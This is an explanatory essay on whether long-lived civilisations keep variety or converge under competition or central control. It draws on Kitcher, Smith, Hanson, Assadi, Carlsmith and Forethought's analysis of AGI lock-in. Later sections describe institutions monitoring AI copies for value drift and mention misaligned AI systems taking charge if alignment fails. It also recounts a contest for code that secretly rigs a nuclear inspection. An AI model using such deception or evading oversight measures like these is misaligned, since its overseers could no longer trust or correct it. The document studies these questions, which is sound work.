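# Variety and specialisation in the long-run future of intelligent civilisations

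## What variety and specialisation mean, and when they conflict

An intelligent civilisation that lasts for thousands or millions of years can keep many ways of living, thinking and organising, or it can concentrate on the few that work best. Philosophers, economists, biologists and AI researchers disagree about which course it will take and which it should take. Nobody has observed a technological civilisation that old, so these researchers reason from smaller cases, such as microbial colonies, firms, scientific fields and trading nations.

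Research funding is one of these smaller cases. A society can put all its researchers on the leading method, or it can keep some on weaker methods. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with the X-rays, so they all use X-rays and have not yet found the structure. Each of them chose sensibly, but the group would have done better if a few had built models.

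Kitcher works out when a group should divide. Suppose that a method with *n* people on it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how fast it responds to extra people. The first few people add a lot and later ones add little. If the two methods cannot both succeed, the best number to put on the stronger method, out of a workforce of *N*, is

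*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

and dividing pays whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. Take a stronger method with *p*₁ = 0.6, a weaker one with *p*₂ = 0.3, *k* = 0.02 and 100 researchers. The best split is about 67 to 33, which gives a 59% chance of success, against 52% if everyone joins the stronger method. With fewer than about 35 researchers, they should all join it. The shape of the returns matters too. Some methods yield little until a critical mass of people has gathered, and if a method needs the whole workforce or more to reach its full promise, Kitcher's answer is to concentrate.

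Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving a continent would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and he thinks science was better off because they did.

AI research faces this choice now. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading conferences. They found fewer than 340 a year with a language-model keyword through 2022, but 3,720 in 2025, nearly a fifth of the total of 19,800. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that the field has concentrated too heavily on one architecture and that this narrows the search for better ones. The count doesn't show whether they are right, because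 four-fifths of the papers had no language-model keyword, and Kitcher's formula gives a large share to a method whose prospects really are much better.

### Measuring variety

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, finds the same three components wherever scientists talk about diversity: the number of kinds, the balance between them (how much there is of each) and their disparity (how different they are from each other). Stirling uses "variety" only for the number of kinds. Here the word has its everyday sense, which covers all three.

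Measuring only one component can be misleading. Twenty species of beetle make a less varied community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Balance also matters. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, points out that there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human, so for global ecology there is effectively one species.

The *effective number* of kinds defines that last idea precisely. It is based on Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain an observer would be about the kind of a randomly chosen member. If *pᵢ* is the share of kind *i*, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, and the effective number is e^*H*. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, interprets this as the number of equally common kinds that would give the same diversity.

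If ten cultures each have a tenth of the people, each contributes 0.1 × ln 10 to the entropy, so the total is ln 10 and the effective number is 10. If one culture instead has 91% of the people and the other nine have 1% each, the large culture contributes about 0.086 and the nine small ones together contribute about 0.414. The entropy is then about 0.500, and the effective number is about 1.65.

Other weightings give other answers. If a rare culture matters as much as a common one, the count is still ten. If only the dominance of the largest culture matters, the count is 1/0.91, or about 1.1. Leinster places these measures on a continuous scale, with the entropy measure between them, and doesn't regard any point on it as the right one. Two people can therefore disagree about how varied the same future is without either being mistaken.

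The effective number also treats all kinds as completely different, so it can miss large changes in how similar they are. Using US census data from 1850 to 2010, Van Dam found that the effective number of industries rose from about 10 in 1850 to about 80 around 1960, then fell. Van Dam also calculated a version that counts industries as less distinct the more their occupations overlap. That number fell from about 10 in 1900 to about 4. For much of the period, employment spread over more industries while their workforces grew more alike. Van Dam presents the figures as an illustration and did not clean the data further, so the direction of the trends is more reliable than the exact values.

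### Specialisation, part by part and as a whole

Specialisation narrows a part (a person, firm, species or society) to fewer tasks or conditions and makes it better at handling them. The standard example is the pin factory in *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Making a pin took about eighteen operations, divided among workers so that, for example, one man drew the wire, another straightened it and a third cut it. Smith had seen ten poorly equipped men make more than 48,000 pins a day between them, or 4,800 each. Working alone and untrained, each would have made fewer than twenty a day, and perhaps none.

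Smith traces the gain to three things. First, people get quicker at a task they repeat. A blacksmith new to nail-making made two or three hundred bad nails a day, while boys who had never done any other work made more than 2,300. Second, they lose no time changing tools and places. Third, people who attend to one small operation tend to invent machines for it. Smith tells of a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. He tied a string from the valve to another part of the engine so that the valve would open and shut without him while he played.

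When workers in the pin factory specialise, variety moves from within each worker to the differences between workers. Ecologists who survey a forest in plots make the same distinction, separating the variety inside the average plot from the variety between plots. In the version van Dam uses, the two multiply to give the total. Suppose eighteen workers each spend equal time on all eighteen operations. Variety within each worker is 18, variety between workers is 1 because they are all alike, and the total is 18. If each worker instead takes a single operation, variety within each worker falls to 1, variety between workers rises to 18, and the total is still 18.

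In Smith's account the total then grows as well, because new trades appear. Linen-making alone came to employ flax growers, bleachers, smoothers and others, and even philosophy became a trade with its own branches. So specialisation and variety conflict inside the worker, who can do less than before, and support each other in the economy, which contains more kinds of worker. (How far this can go before a society becomes hard to change is a separate matter.)

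Goldfeder and colleagues argue that each AI system should specialise, because an organism, a firm or a learning algorithm that closely fits one kind of problem will usually outperform one that spreads its resources over many. They expect this to produce a wider range of systems overall. Their case is weaker where tasks share an underlying structure, because training on several tasks together can then improve performance, as they acknowledge.

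The conflict becomes serious when a whole society specialises, rather than just its members. Workers who each do a different narrow task can still make a pin together. But if a society narrows to one research method, one crop or one creed, nobody inside it keeps the alternatives. Other societies may still have them if they narrowed in different directions. If they all made the same choice, the result is a monoculture, a population made up almost entirely of one kind or near-copies of it.

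Variety within a society and variety between societies need separate names because they can move in opposite directions. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *The Fate of Culture* that trade often has this effect. If two societies of equal size each have their own music and no access to the other's, variety within each is 1 (one kind of music) and variety between them is 2 (two distinct musical cultures). If they then trade until people in both places listen to the two kinds equally, variety within each rises to 2 and variety between them falls to 1. Residents have more music to choose from, but travellers no longer find different music across the border. Cowen considers the gain large, but he also thinks that some small cultures, such as Bhutan's, owe their distinctive character to a lack of internal variety, and that exchange can destroy that character.

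Most present-day differences between people, at least those that surveys can measure, are within countries. When Muthukrishna and colleagues compared attitudes in the United States and China with those in other countries, 10 to 20% of the variation was between countries, according to figures in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*.

### Selection, exploration and exploitation

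Selection is the process by which some kinds spread and others vanish because they survive, grow or are copied at different rates. Bryson and Stewart, in *Diversity versus Structure*, give the example of microbes living on a fruit. When a warm-blooded animal eats the fruit, the temperature jumps and most of the microbes die. The few that happen to be suited to the heat breed a new population. When the microbes leave the animal, the temperature drops and the same thing happens in reverse. The population survives because its members differ, although most of them die at each change.

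Evolution has also produced complex organisms that can individually detect a change and adjust to it. Bryson and Stewart doubt that a civilisation could always do without variety by becoming similarly adaptable. Such adaptability depends on changes that recur, and they think the universe keeps producing new complexity. They also expect populations to keep outgrowing what their surroundings can support. Their arguments, made in a short paper, rest on general principles rather than experiments.

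People and organisations, unlike populations of microbes, can plan how to divide their effort between exploration and exploitation. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) describes this choice. Exploration means trying options of unknown worth, and exploitation means using the best option known so far. Both take time and money, so more of one means less of the other. An organisation that only explores collects half-developed ideas and becomes good at nothing, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a merely adequate method.

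March thinks learning favours exploitation, whose rewards come sooner and are more certain. Each gain in skill at the current method also makes switching less attractive, so an organisation can become so practised at an inferior activity that it never properly tries a better one. The same problem arises for a person, a firm and a whole society, and what is good for one need not be good for the others. Stirling notes that deliberate diversification has drawbacks too, since it means backing options that look worse and can sacrifice common standards and economies of scale.

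Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do almost all the work that people can do, would remove some old limits on uniformity. Nobody can duplicate a skilled person, and death has always removed the holders of any set of values. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how an AGI that enforces a constitution might escape both limits. Its owners could store copies of its neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Such a system could help to produce lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. But people who can design minds could also make kinds of mind that evolution never produced, so the technology by itself does not determine whether variety increases or decreases.

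### Three questions that need separate answers

Arguments about variety often fail to distinguish between what will happen, what works best and what would be good. Cowen's account of Tahiti illustrates the differences. Tahitians neglected or gave up many traditional arts, such as making fine bark cloth, because the work did not pay or had lost status to Western goods. That is a fact about which practices spread. Polynesians are also much better off materially than before Europeans arrived, so by one measure the new ways worked better. Whether the gain was worth the loss is a question about values, and Cowen says it has no simple answer.

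An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Kitcher's chemists needed variety and lost it anyway, so variety can be useful and still disappear. What works best also depends on the goal and the time span, since March's organisations can do well for years with habits that later ruin them. As for what would be good, *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2022) distinguishes valuing variety for its effects from valuing it for its own sake. Someone who values it for its own sake might want to keep a culture even if it solves no problem better than its neighbours do.

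Some writers expect competition to favour whatever spreads fastest, some expect or want lasting central control, and others think distance will split civilisation into many kinds. Among those who ask what a civilisation should do, some want many separate cultures to keep competing, and some want a civilisation to explore first and commit later. Writers also disagree about facts: whether divided groups find better solutions, whether specialisation makes a society harder to change, whether political division sped up progress in the past, and whether AI is already making human thought more uniform.

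## The view that competition will favour whatever spreads fastest

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen to intelligent life if nobody steered the competition between future minds. He describes two ways evolution could keep producing complexity and still eliminate everything people care about, contrary to many people's assumption that it tends towards more worthwhile creatures.

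In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people have moved their minds onto computers and outsource one mental task after another to standard software modules, because the modules are cheaper. Eventually the economy may run on modules alone, with no conscious person among them. In the other, minds stay conscious but give up art, games, humour and love. Humans may have evolved such habits partly to display qualities that are hard to fake. If a cheap test can certify the same qualities, a worker who spends evenings on music is at a disadvantage against one who spends them working. Bostrom presents both scenarios as possibilities, not predictions. He thinks that under some conditions only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, could prevent them.

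### How farming replaced foraging

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well, since the definition concerns only how it comes about. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election.

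Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than foragers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse nourished than foragers and had more disease. Most people would probably not have chosen this change for the whole species, but nobody was in a position to choose. Assadi calls this account a plausible reading of the evidence, which leaves room for other causes.

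### How a small advantage takes over

Farming had a large advantage over foraging, but a small one is enough if it lasts. Suppose two types of mind, firm or culture share a population, and one of them grows 1% a year faster than the other. The ratio between them then rises by a factor of 1.01 each year, whether the population as a whole is growing or shrinking. For the faster type to go from 1% to 99% of the total, the ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, which is a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The time this takes is

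*t* = ln 9,801 / ln 1.01 ≈ 924 years.

With an advantage of 0.1% it takes about 9,200 years, which is still short for a civilisation that lasts a million years. Starting from a tiny share makes little difference. With the 1% advantage, a type that begins as one in a million reaches 99% in about 1,850 years.

Variety rises before it falls. The effective number of types is about 1.06 at the start, when nearly everyone belongs to the slower type. It reaches 2 after about 460 years, when the population is evenly split, and then drops back to 1.06. Someone who measured variety at the halfway point might see no cause for concern.

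The calculation assumes that descendants resemble their ancestors, that no new types appear, and that the advantage stays the same. In modern societies the advantage often doesn't last. If technology changes after 50 years and begins to reward something else, the faster type has only gone from 1% to about 1.6%. Assadi gives this as one reason why people today may underrate selection: each level of technology passes before the institutions that suit it best can spread everywhere. Wealth is another reason. Countries that live far above subsistence can afford costly choices, and he suggests the restrictions that many of them place on nuclear power as an example. (The economist Robin Hanson regards weak selection as a danger in itself, because it permits cultural drift, a change in norms that nothing keeps on an adaptive course.)

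Both protections may be temporary. Technological change may slow once engineers have explored most of what physics allows. Wealth per person must stop growing if there is a limit to what people can extract from fixed resources. A growing population could then push incomes back towards subsistence.

### Selection at the edge of settled space

Competition can also favour a type that is poor at everything except getting somewhere first. Hanson (1998) models this for interstellar settlement in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star system, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. The first seed to reach an empty oasis keeps it. Hanson assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that colonies are free to act on their values, and that nobody enforces property rights over empty systems.

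In simplified form, the number of new colonies that each frontier colony founds is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the resources it has gathered by launch, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Waiting longer raises *R* but loses time. Faster seeds save time but cost more, and more of them may fail on the way.

Suppose each frontier colony founds ten successors. Some colonies could get ahead by launching their seeds earlier or sending them faster, while founding fewer successors. Their descendants would form the new frontier and could get ahead in the same way. This stops only when *G*, the number of successors per colony, has fallen to 1. Each colony then grows enormously, uses everything it has to launch seeds, and loses all but one of them on the way. A colony that kept some resources for art or comfort would fall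 behind.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind the front still have their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry to catch up rather than stay and build something lasting. He wrote the paper partly to explain why astronomers see so many unused resources and no aliens. He describes his assumptions as reasonable, but not the only ones possible.

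According to *Space races*, a later analysis of fast settlement, Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts on them over many generations. If a civilisation instead sent ships directly to very distant targets, there would be few generations, and competitive pressure might lead to different strategies. The founders' values would then be more likely to survive.

### Minds and firms that anyone can copy

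Selection among humans is slow because a generation takes decades, and it is imprecise because children differ from their parents and often reject their values. Copying software removes both obstacles. Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that cheap copies of human minds could once again make Darwinian evolution of values a powerful force. He expected that most such minds would value life even when it was hard or short, that they would reproduce quickly, and that wages would fall while total wealth rose.

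In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) develops this view into a detailed forecast. An "em", or brain emulation, is a computer model with the same cells and connections as a particular human brain, and therefore the same skills and habits. Once copies of about a thousand scanned people compete for jobs, he expects almost all wages to fall to no more than about four times the cost of running an em. He also expects the economy to double every few weeks. If one kind of em doubled its numbers every 30 days and another every 31, the faster kind would grow from 1% to 99% of the total in about 34 years.

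Employers could reduce variety quickly by picking the best candidate for a job and making a million copies. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with Horgan, Hanson said that most ems (emulated human minds) would descend from a few hundred humans. Hanson's book describes slightly less concentration, with most wages going to the thousand most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. If those clans were equally large and made up the whole population, the effective number of human originals would be 1,000, in a population that Hanson expects to reach many billions. He also expects members of the leading clans to know each other very well and discriminate against rarer clans, making it harder for uncommon types to get started. Products would also become plainer and less varied.

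Some critics think Hanson understates how much competition would reduce variety. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), asks why employers who copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people would not choose the most robot-like ones, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. In that case, much of the recognisably human society in Hanson's book would never appear.

The book assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability. Language models have since advanced much faster than brain scanning, so Hanson's order of events now looks unlikely. But the argument about selection depends on copying, and AI systems are as easy to copy as ems would be.

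Dwarkesh Patel applies this view to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). Human firms differ, and the bad ones fail, but a successful one can't reproduce itself. It can open a new branch, but the people it hires there bring their own habits. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who says this is why the descendants of one superb company haven't taken over every market. A firm staffed by AIs could copy its best engineer, a team that works well together, or the entire organisation with everything it has learned. It could also put copies of its chief executive into every management job.

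Such firms might grow very large, because copies of one mind can coordinate easily. But Patel doesn't think a single firm would necessarily take over the economy, because planners inside a giant company need an outside test of whether their plans work, and a market provides one through profits and losses. He also expects much specialisation within each firm. When the cost of training is spread across thousands of copies, it is worth training the AI that runs a data centre to know every component in depth. The economy could therefore contain more kinds of expert than today, though those experts would come from far fewer independent origins. Patel gives his account only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

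### Three things that could stop it

Hanson (2008) writes that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could ban practices that win out in competition but that almost nobody wants. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but political units have grown from bands to superpowers, which might suggest that one eventually will. It would also have to last, because if it split into competing states after a million years, most of the future would still be open to selection.

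Independent parties can sometimes cooperate without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for places, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. States did something similar when they agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Rival states often find this harder because they can't bind themselves. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and consider giving it 60% of the disputed resources instead of fighting. The weaker country has to worry that its rival will use those resources to demand more. Each side could leave a large sum with a third party as security, or the two could build machines together to enforce the treaty. But technology also helps cheats. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write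 honest-looking code that would secretly rig an imaginary nuclear inspection. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, letting a state get credit for dismantling a weapon it had kept.

A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. People in the Andaman Islands could keep foraging as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. It is unclear whether space would protect its settlers in the same way.

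Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

He gives no figures, so these are only illustrations. Someone who puts the three probabilities at 60%, 60% and 50% gets a lower bound of 18%. A more optimistic person, with 50%, 30% and 20%, still gets 3%. If all three are equal, each has to be below about 22% to bring the bound under 1%. This supports his main claim that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future can dismiss the possibility. These figures apply only if humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. With a 10% chance that it doesn't, the 18% bound falls to about 16%.

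The result is a lower bound because an evolutionary future could still happen if one of the conditions holds, for example if a world government decided not to interfere. But the result depends on the premise that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent, which is the weakest part of the argument. Farming supports this premise, but some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries though they were not obviously the most competitive ones available. If the absence of all three conditions made an evolutionary future only 70% likely, the 18% would fall to about 13%.

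### Wasteful races and competitors that want only growth

In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that how much coordination can achieve depends on what the competitors want. In an arms race, each country builds weapons because the others do, and all would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money elsewhere. A race to settle space could waste resources in the same way. Everyone gains from an enforceable agreement, so the obstacles are the practical ones that rival states face today. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will help overcome them.

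An agreement to slow down won't restrain a competitor that values growth for its own sake, because it offers that competitor nothing. Such competitors are usually called "locusts", though the name can make them sound like mindless pests. A locust wants to expand and consume as fast as possible, rather than gather resources to build something with later.

Locusts win only if their values give them some advantage. According to the *strategy-stealing assumption*, a term that the AI researcher Paul Christiano took from game theory, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever their rivals do. For example, someone who wants to create happy lives, competing with an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, first needs the same energy, territory and security as the AI and can get them in the same way. The two differ only in what they eventually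 do with those resources.

Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to space on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagines two neighbouring civilisations, the Locusts and the Eudaimonians, that begin to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with rich and happy lives. Shulman concludes that spreading happiness seems little harder than just spreading, because the Eudaimonians can settle as aggressively as the Locusts at first and start on the happy lives once their territory is safe.

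This argument is weaker if burning resources makes ships faster. A locust might destroy most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which would make no sense to anyone who wanted to use the galaxy. If two civilisations set out at the same time at constant speeds and one is 1% faster, the slower one arrives first only within a ball whose radius is about 50 times the distance between their starting points. For civilisations that start ten light-years apart, that radius is about 500 light-years, and the faster one gets everything beyond it. If they start a billion light-years apart, the ball is larger than the region that either could ever reach, because the universe is expanding, and the slower one gets nearly half of that region. Shulman's optimism is therefore better justified for distant rivals than for neighbours, unless burning resources adds almost nothing to a ship's speed.

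Good values could be a handicap in more ordinary ways too. An agent that refuses to lie or break promises has fewer options than one that doesn't. The most competitive strategy might involve tyranny or suffering, and people with good values would not want to win that way. They may have to use resources to protect frail human beings or to make sure their successors share their values, while a careless rival does neither. They may also lose time by stopping to think about what is worth doing while a rival goes ahead. Free societies have done well over the past century, but that is a short record from which to conclude that no harsher system could beat them.

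Some of these handicaps would also affect rivals with bad values, who may have their own rules or something fragile to protect. Biological humans could also lose every job to AIs without their values losing out. Parents who hire a security guard don't need to be good at fighting, because the guard protects what they care about.

Carlsmith's remedy for locusts is to prevent anyone from creating them, or to stop them before they become powerful. That could mean limits on reproduction, space settlement and military growth, backed by extensive surveillance and control. He worries this would bring tyranny or stagnation, but still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of such prevention.

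### When competition creates new niches

Real advantages often shrink as more competitors crowd into the same activity, but in the growth-rate example the faster type keeps its full advantage however common it becomes. Suppose instead that the 1% advantage falls steadily as the type spreads, reaches zero at 60% of the population, and becomes a disadvantage above that. Competition then keeps the population at a stable 60 to 40 mixture, and the effective number of types stays at about 1.96. Types can also beat each other in a circle, so that none is best against all the others.

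One type's success can also create openings for others. Farming displaced foraging, but farm surpluses later supported potters, priests and soldiers. In Hanson's model of settlement, the first wave takes the resources that allow rapid growth and leaves the rest, so a slower wave with very different preferences could live on what remains. He admits he has not analysed such waves carefully. A slower wave that started from the same place and moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would have covered less than half as much space at any given time. Even in Hanson's em economy, the best work teams combine different sources of information and styles of thinking.

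These are good reasons to doubt that competition ends in a monoculture. They give less reason to expect that the things Bostrom feared losing would survive, because a niche supports only those who can compete in it. An economy could have millions of kinds of specialist, none of whom makes music for pleasure. How bad that would be depends partly on which valuable traits come with competence. Carlsmith thinks consciousness might be one of them, if any mind clever enough to model itself is conscious. He is less confident about kindness, since cooperating with equals can benefit those who do it, but caring for the weak often doesn't.

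## The view that lasting central control will, or should, set the course

A central authority that was strong enough and lasted long enough could protect people and practices that competition would otherwise eliminate. Some writers think AI will make such control possible for millions of years. Some also think civilisation may not survive without more central control than it has now. These claims need separate arguments, because whether lasting control is feasible doesn't determine whether it would be good or terrible.

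In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in detail that AGI would let people build institutions that pursue any of a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say little about whether anyone would want to build such institutions.

Under their definition of lock-in, a feature of the long-run future is notably uncertain before a certain time, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations. Human extinction is a lock-in event, and so is the departure of many independent groups of space settlers if nobody can ever coordinate them again. *Global value lock-in* is a narrower concept, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller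 set than before and are very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside it.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* instead describes lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this wording because an AI built to dislike a change might be able to make that change but never do so. They admit that their own definition has the drawback of covering both a ruler who rashly fixes a personal opinion in place and a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

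### Storing values without errors

Writing lets people influence distant descendants, but it preserves only a little of what they thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An AGI could discuss a constitution with its founders at length, learn how they would treat difficult cases, and later answer questions about new ones. If engineers also learned to emulate human brains, they could store emulations of the founders.

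Computer memory makes occasional errors, so a stored mind would slowly change unless something corrected it. In an online discussion of the document, Finnveden estimated how much copying this would take. Suppose each bit has a chance of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping on any one day, a rate taken from a reported figure for ordinary working memory. The computer keeps several copies of each bit, and once a day it resets them all to whatever the majority show. An error then becomes permanent only if most of the copies flip on the same day. A billion years contains about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, and a petabyte (a million gigabytes) contains 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, which gives these results:

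| Copies of each bit | Flips in one day that cause an error | Chance of an error in one bit over a billion years | Expected errors in a petabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.6% | nearly every bit |
| 3 | 2 | about 2.5 in 10 billion | about 2 million |
| 5 | 3 | about 1 in 10²⁰ | about 0.0001 |

With five copies, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact. To guard against fires and earthquakes, the owners could keep five copies at each of five separate sites, which takes 25 times the original storage. If each site has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed on any day, and the owners replace a lost site within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site survives throughout. Three sites would not be enough, since all three would be destroyed on the same day about once every 2.7 million years.

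These figures depend on failures being independent. If some event had even a one-in-a-billion chance each year of destroying all five sites at once, the chance of losing everything over a billion years would be 63%. Copying therefore protects against ordinary accidents, but not against worldwide catastrophes or deliberate attacks. It also needs a working civilisation to supply electricity and spare parts. Finnveden thinks that protecting every bit in this way would use enough resources to seriously handicap a civilisation, but that protecting only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers, would use little.

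### Keeping an institution loyal to its goal

A stored constitution also needs someone to carry it out. Rulers today depend on officials and soldiers who have aims of their own, whereas AGI systems could do every job an institution needs to survive. This requires *alignment*, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors think lock-in needs only a relatively easy version. The systems need no more than human-level ability, and an institution without rivals could use slow, expensive methods to inspect them. The systems' values would not have to match the founders' exactly, because the founders might still prefer such systems to a long line of human successors. If people never solve even this version of alignment, Finnveden and his co-authors expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, rather than ordinary human politics to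 continue.

An AGI's values may change as it learns. It has to learn new facts and methods to act competently, and its values may be mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be. Error correction wouldn't prevent this, because the computer would be working correctly while the values changed. The concepts in its goal could also shift in meaning. An AI told to preserve democracy might come to understand "democracy" differently after centuries of social change.

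The proposed remedy is to give less power to minds that have learned a lot and more to minds that haven't changed. The institution could reset its workers often to an earlier state. For an important decision, it could start several copies of the original AI, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their conclusions. Less-informed copies could supervise better-informed ones and raise an alarm if the better-informed copies recommended something the original would never have accepted.

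How well voting works depends on why minds drift. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of drifting, a majority will drift only about once in 100,000 cases, but if one persuasive argument would sway all five, the risk stays at 1%. Identical copies share their weaknesses, so an institution that wanted to preserve a single set of values would have reason to vary the minds that guard it. It could also forbid its AIs to think about dangerous subjects. When a reader asked how any filter could recognise a dangerous line of reasoning, Finnveden suggested an extremely cautious one, but added that it seemed a bad idea. Most AIs would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything that resembled ethics.

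The document presents this step as less certain than the others. It identifies no credible objection to total stability, but it doesn't rule out every possible source of drift.

### Keeping out disasters and rivals

In the last step, they suppose that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power, and ask whether it could keep that power. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction or permanent collapse at about one in 10,000 per century. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of such a disaster within a million years would be 63%. An AI civilisation should be much harder to destroy. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by darkening the sky and killing crops, and computers could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

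Loyal AIs would outnumber human opponents and could watch each of them constantly. A less intrusive institution might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Alien civilisations are the main exception, since they could be stronger than the institution when it first met them.

Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by stagnating completely, though few people would want this.

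### How short-term power could become permanent

The philosopher William MacAskill describes further mechanisms, including immortality, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If Stalin could have uploaded his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the government, police and army with copies of himself. Historical evidence on how much immortality matters is mixed. Caplan considers succession by far the largest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, evidently because most lose power in other ways.

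Rulers could also choose the values of their successors. Most future minds will probably be AIs, and their makers will decide what they want. A dictator whose subjects were all designed to approve of the regime would not need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, parents and companies might give every new mind the moral opinions of their own time, which would end the progress that comes from new generations disagreeing with old ones. Religious believers might also remove their own capacity to doubt, and party members might make their own loyalty permanent.

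Some causes of upheaval may simply run out. Once a society reaches *technological maturity*, the point at which it has invented every major technology, no new machine can overturn the existing order. (MacAskill also thinks that whoever first receives star systems might keep them indefinitely, if they are easy to defend.)

A government would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill uses the term *lock-in escape velocity* for a process in which a government uses each period of secure rule to secure a longer one. Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40.

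Whether such a government lasts forever depends on how its risk of failure changes. If each term is twice as long as the last, 27 terms cover a billion years. With a 5% risk in every term, the government has a 42% chance of lasting a million years and a 25% chance of lasting a billion, but it will eventually fall. If the risk instead halves with each term, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about a 90% chance of never falling.

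Finnveden and colleagues add that lock-in is more likely over long periods. If a society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years and a greater than 99.99% chance within 10,000. A society could avoid this only by making such states permanently unlikely, which would itself be a form of stability.

### Competition and decay

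Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he describes lock-in as one of the less developed parts of his case. He expects technology to reduce many causes of change, including death, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to monitor what happens, but he sees no similar reason for it to stop societies from attacking each other.

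Attacks could still stop for much the same reasons that Assadi lists: one power could come to dominate, the great powers could divide the galaxy by treaty, or defenders could have a strong advantage. Karnofsky adds a reason to take dominance by one power seriously, since whoever first develops AI that automates research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. Finnveden accepts that rivalry between several powers could prevent lock-in, but sees a real chance that they would either agree on a stable compromise or each become stable separately.

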